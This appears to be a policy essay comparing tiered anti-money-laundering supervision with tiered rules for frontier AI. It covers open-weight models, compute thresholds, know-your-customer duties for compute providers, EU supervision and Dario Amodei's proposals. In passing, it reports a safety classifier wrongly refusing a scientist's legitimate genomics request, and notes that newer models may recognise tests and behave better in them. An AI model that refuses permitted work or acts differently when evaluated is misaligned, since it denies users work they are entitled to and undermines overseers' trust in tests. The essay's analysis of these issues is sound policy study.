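The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and try to remove its safeguards. Such models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by about three months and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer gap for hacking skills, which suggests that general scores are an unreliable guide to any particular danger.

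These gaps imply that if a closed developer restricts a dangerous ability in January, people could find something similar in an open model between April and August. That is an opportunity for displacement, like the one that unsupervised American estate agents offer to launderers, but there is no evidence that misusers have switched to open models because of tiered rules. The rules also didn't create this opportunity, because DeepSeek released strong open models in January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's law applied.

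In one small case, an honest user did move to a lower tier. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro 2026) describes how the computational biologist Rob Patro asked Claude Fable 5 to help rewrite a genomics program he maintains. The model's safety classifier rejected the request at once and offered to pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic designed this fallback, which makes sense if the older model is too weak to do serious harm with the same request. But Patro had done nothing suspicious. His position was much like that of a remittance firm that a bank turns away because of its line of business. Anthropic has since reported fewer mistaken refusals from Fable 5.1, though they are still more likely than with Opus 5. A single complaint is suggestive at best, and Anthropic set the tiers itself.

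### Just below the line

Developers could also avoid duties by keeping their training runs below a compute threshold. Economists looked for similar avoidance in American house sales by checking whether prices clustered just under a reporting threshold, and they had many years of records to work with. The same test would be hard to run on AI because there are very few models, and the training figures for many of them are secret.

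Even if developers' true figures were public, two models just below California's line of 10²⁶ operations would be weak evidence of avoidance. Epoch AI places about 15 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. If no developer were avoiding the line and models were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, fewer than one, on average, would fall between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but two or more would land there by chance about 15% of the time. Developers also have ordinary reasons to train smaller models, which are cheaper to run. An internal email about stopping a training run early would be far better evidence, but none is public.

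### A fortnight without Fable

The clearest documented response to a rule is Anthropic's withdrawal of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Patro recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and that the US government placed export controls on both models three days later. The controls barred Anthropic from serving the models to anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own employees. Anthropic had no practical way to verify every user's citizenship and faced severe penalties for mistakes, so it withdrew both models. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks of negotiations, and Anthropic restored access.

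Unlike internal deployment and open-weight models, this would not have happened without the rule. It shows that strict treatment of a few models can lead a developer to cut off a whole class of users, in this case everyone, when checking them individually is too difficult. Banks did the same to money-transfer firms. But de-risking is only half of displacement, which also depends on where the excluded users go. Some of Fable's users may have turned to a competitor, an open model or an older Claude, and others may have waited. Patro's account doesn't cover where they went, and two weeks is little time to change suppliers.

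## How far the comparison holds, and what it suggests for AI rules

### Borrowing from finance

Anthropic might not have had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone if it had been able to verify its users' citizenship. For decades, banks have had to identify their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power.

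The scheme covers only customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would find out who owns the customer, keep records, and report anyone who fits a high-risk profile set by the government. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out how many operations a customer has used without looking at its data. It is harder for them to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one.

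Egan and Heim take two warnings from finance. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and compliance stayed low until the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty. Bank customers also learned to split their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of it to act. The companies could compare records, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

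*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is about how people use models after training. It considers three existing systems as possible patterns for overseeing that use: the anti-money-laundering regime, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and the reporting of aviation accidents. Ansari calls the anti-money-laundering regime "structurally the closest analogue" because private intermediaries check huge numbers of small transactions.

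Ansari draws more favourable lessons from finance than the evidence supports. One is that identity checks are feasible on a large scale, but company-formation agents asked for certified identification in only about a quarter of their replies to researchers. Another is that authorities update reporting thresholds over time, but the American threshold for cash was $10,000 in both 2001 and 2023, although consumer prices rose by about 70% between those years. Ansari also credits international coordination with helping the regime survive evasion, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much evasion it prevents.

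Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, take FATF as one of their models. Under their proposal, an international body would certify countries for their oversight of AI and leave national regulators to deal with the companies. Certified countries could refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. To keep their certificates, certified countries might also have to write these restrictions into law. Enforcement would then be the default, and countries would have to act together to avoid it.

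That would be a stronger sanction than FATF's grey list, but the certificates could reveal as little about individual companies as FATF's older grades did. Losing a certificate might also have little effect on a country where most of the leading developers are based, unless other countries were willing to do without its models.

### Where AI differs

The table compares the two fields on six points, with an assessment of how each difference affects the three charges. "Stronger" means the charge is more serious for AI than for finance.

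| | Finance | Frontier AI | Missed risks | Paperwork | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms to supervise | Tens of thousands | A few in the top tier | Weaker | Weaker | Little effect |
| Source of the harm | Mostly the customer | User, model or developer | Little effect | Stronger | Weaker for accidents |
| Past cases | Thousands | Very few | Stronger | Stronger | Little effect |
| Worst single failure | Usually limited | Possibly catastrophic | Stronger | Little effect | Stronger |
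| Speed of change | Years | Months | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Testing the product | Seldom possible | Possible | Weaker | Weaker | Little effect |

A supervisor with only a few developers to watch can examine each one closely every year. This should leave less room for box-ticking, but the supervisor can still look in the wrong place, as the Danish supervisor did when it inspected Danske. Small numbers also make it harder to learn what works, because nobody can compare five AI developers the way Gara and colleagues could compare hundreds of Italian banks.

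Launderers can move to another bank, and someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can try another model. But when a model breaks into a company by accident, a rule that makes its developer fix the fault removes the harm instead of moving it elsewhere. On the other hand, an AI developer rates its own product, so it usually has more to gain from a low risk rating than a bank has from a low rating for any one customer.

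The shortage of past cases is a smaller handicap for AI regulators than it seems, because the national risk assessments that Ferwerda and Reuter studied made poor use of the cases they had. But the shortage still leaves regulators with little evidence to challenge a well-written document that describes a model as safe.

A single laundered payment seldom does much damage, so a regime that stops most of them prevents most of the harm. When a single success could be catastrophic, it matters more which users switch to another model instead of giving up. Suppose ten people want a model's help to build a weapon. Nine are amateurs, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and one is an expert with a 5% chance. Stricter safeguards make the amateurs give up, but the expert switches to an open model that is just as useful. The safeguards have stopped nine of the ten people, but the chance that at least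 one succeeds has only fallen from about 5.9% to 5%.

FATF took almost ten years to extend its standards to crypto-assets. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that political institutions move slowly, while AI models took only four years to go from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. When AI improves that quickly, a risk rating can be out of date before a regulator acts on it.

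One large advantage for AI regulators is that they can test the product. They can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one detail, and see whether its behaviour changes. A bank can't do this with a customer such as a flooring importer. The advantage shrinks if models recognise tests and behave better in them, as some of Anthropic's newer models may do.

### The EU chooses 40 institutions

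The EU is about to create a new top tier of anti-money-laundering supervision. According to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), its 27 members have until now turned European directives into differing national laws, which has left gaps in supervision. A single set of rules will apply from 10 July 2027. From 2028, the new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA) will directly supervise 40 of the EU's most complex high-risk financial institutions or groups (AMLA, 2025). National authorities will continue to supervise the rest.

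The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that candidates must operate in at least six member states and have high residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for a firm's controls. AMLA will repeat the selection every three years and may take on more institutions as its resources grow. The size of the top tier therefore depends partly on AMLA's budget, as Black and Baldwin observed of other regulators. The six-country test would normally exclude a bank that operates in only one country, however much money it launders. Residual risk is also hard to judge, because supervisors tend to overrate firms' controls.

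AMLA is at least testing its selection method before relying on it. AML Intelligence (2026) reports that the trial included possible candidates and a representative sample of institutions that AMLA expects to leave with national supervisors, and that the results will help refine the data supervisors collect for the real selection in 2027. AMLA (2026) asked national supervisors for data, due by 15 August, on which institutions meet the entry criteria.

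### Minimum duties in every tier

The record of company-formation agents in places such as Jersey supports a strict minimum, which gives some protection when a rating is wrong. The main argument against it is the cost of full checks on low-risk customers.

AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) specify the information that firms must collect for simplified, standard and enhanced checks, but leave firms some freedom to choose suitable measures.

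The minimum requirements for AI developers should be cheap to meet. They could require every developer of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, record how much computation it used in training, and isolate any test in which a model attempts hacking. California's SB 53 requires none of this from a developer that has never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Random checks below the top tier

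Random inspections can reveal that ratings are wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, but there is little evidence from the financial sector to support them. AMLA's representative sample serves a similar purpose, but the institutions knew they were in it and supplied their own data.

Random checks would be easier for AI regulators in one respect, because they can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. They would need a legal right of access to test closed models. Suppose developers release 200 models below the threshold in a year and two are dangerous. If regulators thoroughly tested 20 models chosen at random, they would have about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the dangerous ones. They could improve on this by running a short automated test on all 200, then thoroughly testing the models with the most worrying results and a few others at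 random.

### Triggers for reclassification

NatWest lowered Fowler Oldfield's risk rating just as the company's cash deposits began to soar. A rule that reopened the rating whenever deposits doubled would have drawn attention to the change much earlier. But a trigger is useless if staff close the alert without investigating, and publishing the threshold encourages people to stay just below it.

AMLA's *RTS on assessment of inherent and residual risk of obliged entities* (2025) will set how often supervisors review a bank's risk rating. Fixed intervals may suit banks, but an AI model can change tier within hours if its developer gives it more computation or better tools. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts.

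Regulators should therefore require new tests when a developer substantially increases the computation a model uses to answer, gives it new tools, trains it further, or reports a serious incident. They could keep some triggers secret to make them harder to avoid, but a secret trigger should lead only to a test by the regulator, since developers need to know their legal duties in advance.

### Ratings from outside the firm

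Danske's case shows the danger of relying on a firm's own account of its risks. Outside raters don't share the firm's interest in a good rating, but they may have other interests, as British professional bodies do when they supervise their own members.

Outside raters may also repeat each other's mistakes. AMLA expects its common method to give it and the national supervisors "the same understanding of risks". This will make ratings easier to compare, but it removes a second opinion. If the method underrates the risk at some type of bank, every supervisor in the EU will underrate it too.

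An AI regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the testers itself, paying them from a levy on developers, and having two teams test the same model with different methods. Testers who don't depend on the developer for their next contract can more easily report unfavorable results.

Google's cloud platform already provides a commercial version of outside control. According to Ansari, it keeps 60 days of prompts and responses for certain advanced models, including several of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's own retention policy. This adds monitoring that the developer can't switch off, though it doesn't rate the model. It also intrudes on customers' privacy, which is a reason to limit it to the most dangerous models.

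### Reviews of the perimeter

Regular reviews could shorten delays like FATF's with crypto exchanges, but they don't ensure that anyone acts on the findings. American officials have known for years about the gap in the rules for lawyers and estate agents, and Congress still hasn't closed it.

California's yearly review of its AI definitions could run into the same problem, because only the legislature can change them. Lawmakers could let the state's Department of Technology extend a few basic duties for a year while they decide. The reviews should cover internal deployment, open models and companies that rent out computing power, since these are where dangerous activity is most likely to escape notice.

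A review should be able to remove duties as well as add them. Egan and Heim expected that the compute threshold might need to fall if training became more efficient, but could rise if society became better at managing the risks.

### Tests of results

Researchers who posed as customers learned things about company-formation agents that FATF's grades had missed. AMLA's new guidelines will also require firms to show how their controls actually reduce the risk of laundering, beyond completing a risk assessment, according to *Risque anti-blanchiment* in the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam. This is the right requirement, but a firm may respond by writing another document. Numerical targets can also cause problems, as NatWest's 30-day target for closing alerts showed.

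AI testers could open ordinary accounts and send dangerous requests without telling the developer which accounts were theirs. Repeated tests like this might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers well before eleven months had passed. The testers would need legal permission and a secure way to handle any dangerous answers.

Accidents are results too, and developers may hide them if every report leads to a penalty. Ansari suggests following aviation, which separates accident reports from liability and has investigators independent of both airlines and regulators. Developers should still have to write down their risk assessments, so that outsiders such as METR can criticise those assessments.

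### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, the head of one of the companies that these changes would affect proposed several of them himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
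- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment.
- Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- A much more capable new model would have to wait before helping to improve later ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested period as 60 to 90 days.
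- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Licensed testers would address companies rating themselves, and embedded evaluators could see for themselves whether a safeguard works instead of relying on written claims. But evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of one outside review this year. A law should require evaluators to rotate between companies and should guarantee their right to report to the regulator.

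The waiting period is harder to judge, because financial supervision has no close equivalent. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, according to Stanton. That is much shorter than the period Amodei suggests for everyone, perhaps because a company that waits alone falls behind. The same problem arises between countries. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with controls on chip exports, better security and action against distillation. These measures might slow foreign developers but wouldn't put them under the same rules.

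His proposals also concentrate on frontier developers. They would strengthen the top tier considerably but do little to detect a dangerous model below it.

### Regulatory capture and small developers

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to hold back competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen).

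In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) had already questioned Amodei's position, asking whether the AI industry should police itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason for someone else to write the details, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

Compliance is a much heavier burden for small American banks than for large ones, which supports Sacks's point about fixed costs. Suppose a full outside test of an AI model costs $2 million. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 40% for a start-up that earns $5 million. An incident-reporting system that costs $10,000 a year would take only 0.2% of the start-up's revenue.

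But this is more an argument against uniform rules than against tiers. A law limited to frontier models would not cover most small custom models, unless it treated every adapted copy of a frontier model as a new one. Egan and Heim made a similar case for a high compute threshold. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a developer at that scale could afford the extra checks.

VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. A regulator that has reason to think a small developer's model is dangerous should pay for the full test itself. The public would benefit from the test, and the developer would have less reason to avoid the regulator.

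### The case for keeping tiers as they are

The AI rules are so new that lawmakers who changed the tiers now would have to guess what is wrong with them. Frequent changes can also make firms too cautious, and some South African banks became too cautious just because they expected new law.

The present tiers also have a sound basis. They direct scarce staff to the developers most likely to build the most capable models, and there is no public evidence that developers or people who misuse models have moved to a lower tier to escape the rules. If six of the 36 staff in the EU unit that evaluates models worked on randomly chosen small models instead, the unit would have a sixth fewer people to evaluate the most capable ones.

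This is a good argument against a large new inspection programme, but a weaker one against changes that need few staff. Regulators could require incident reports from more developers, and new tests when a model changes, without redrawing any tier. Lawmakers could also put an end date on each new duty, so that it lapses unless they find evidence that it works.
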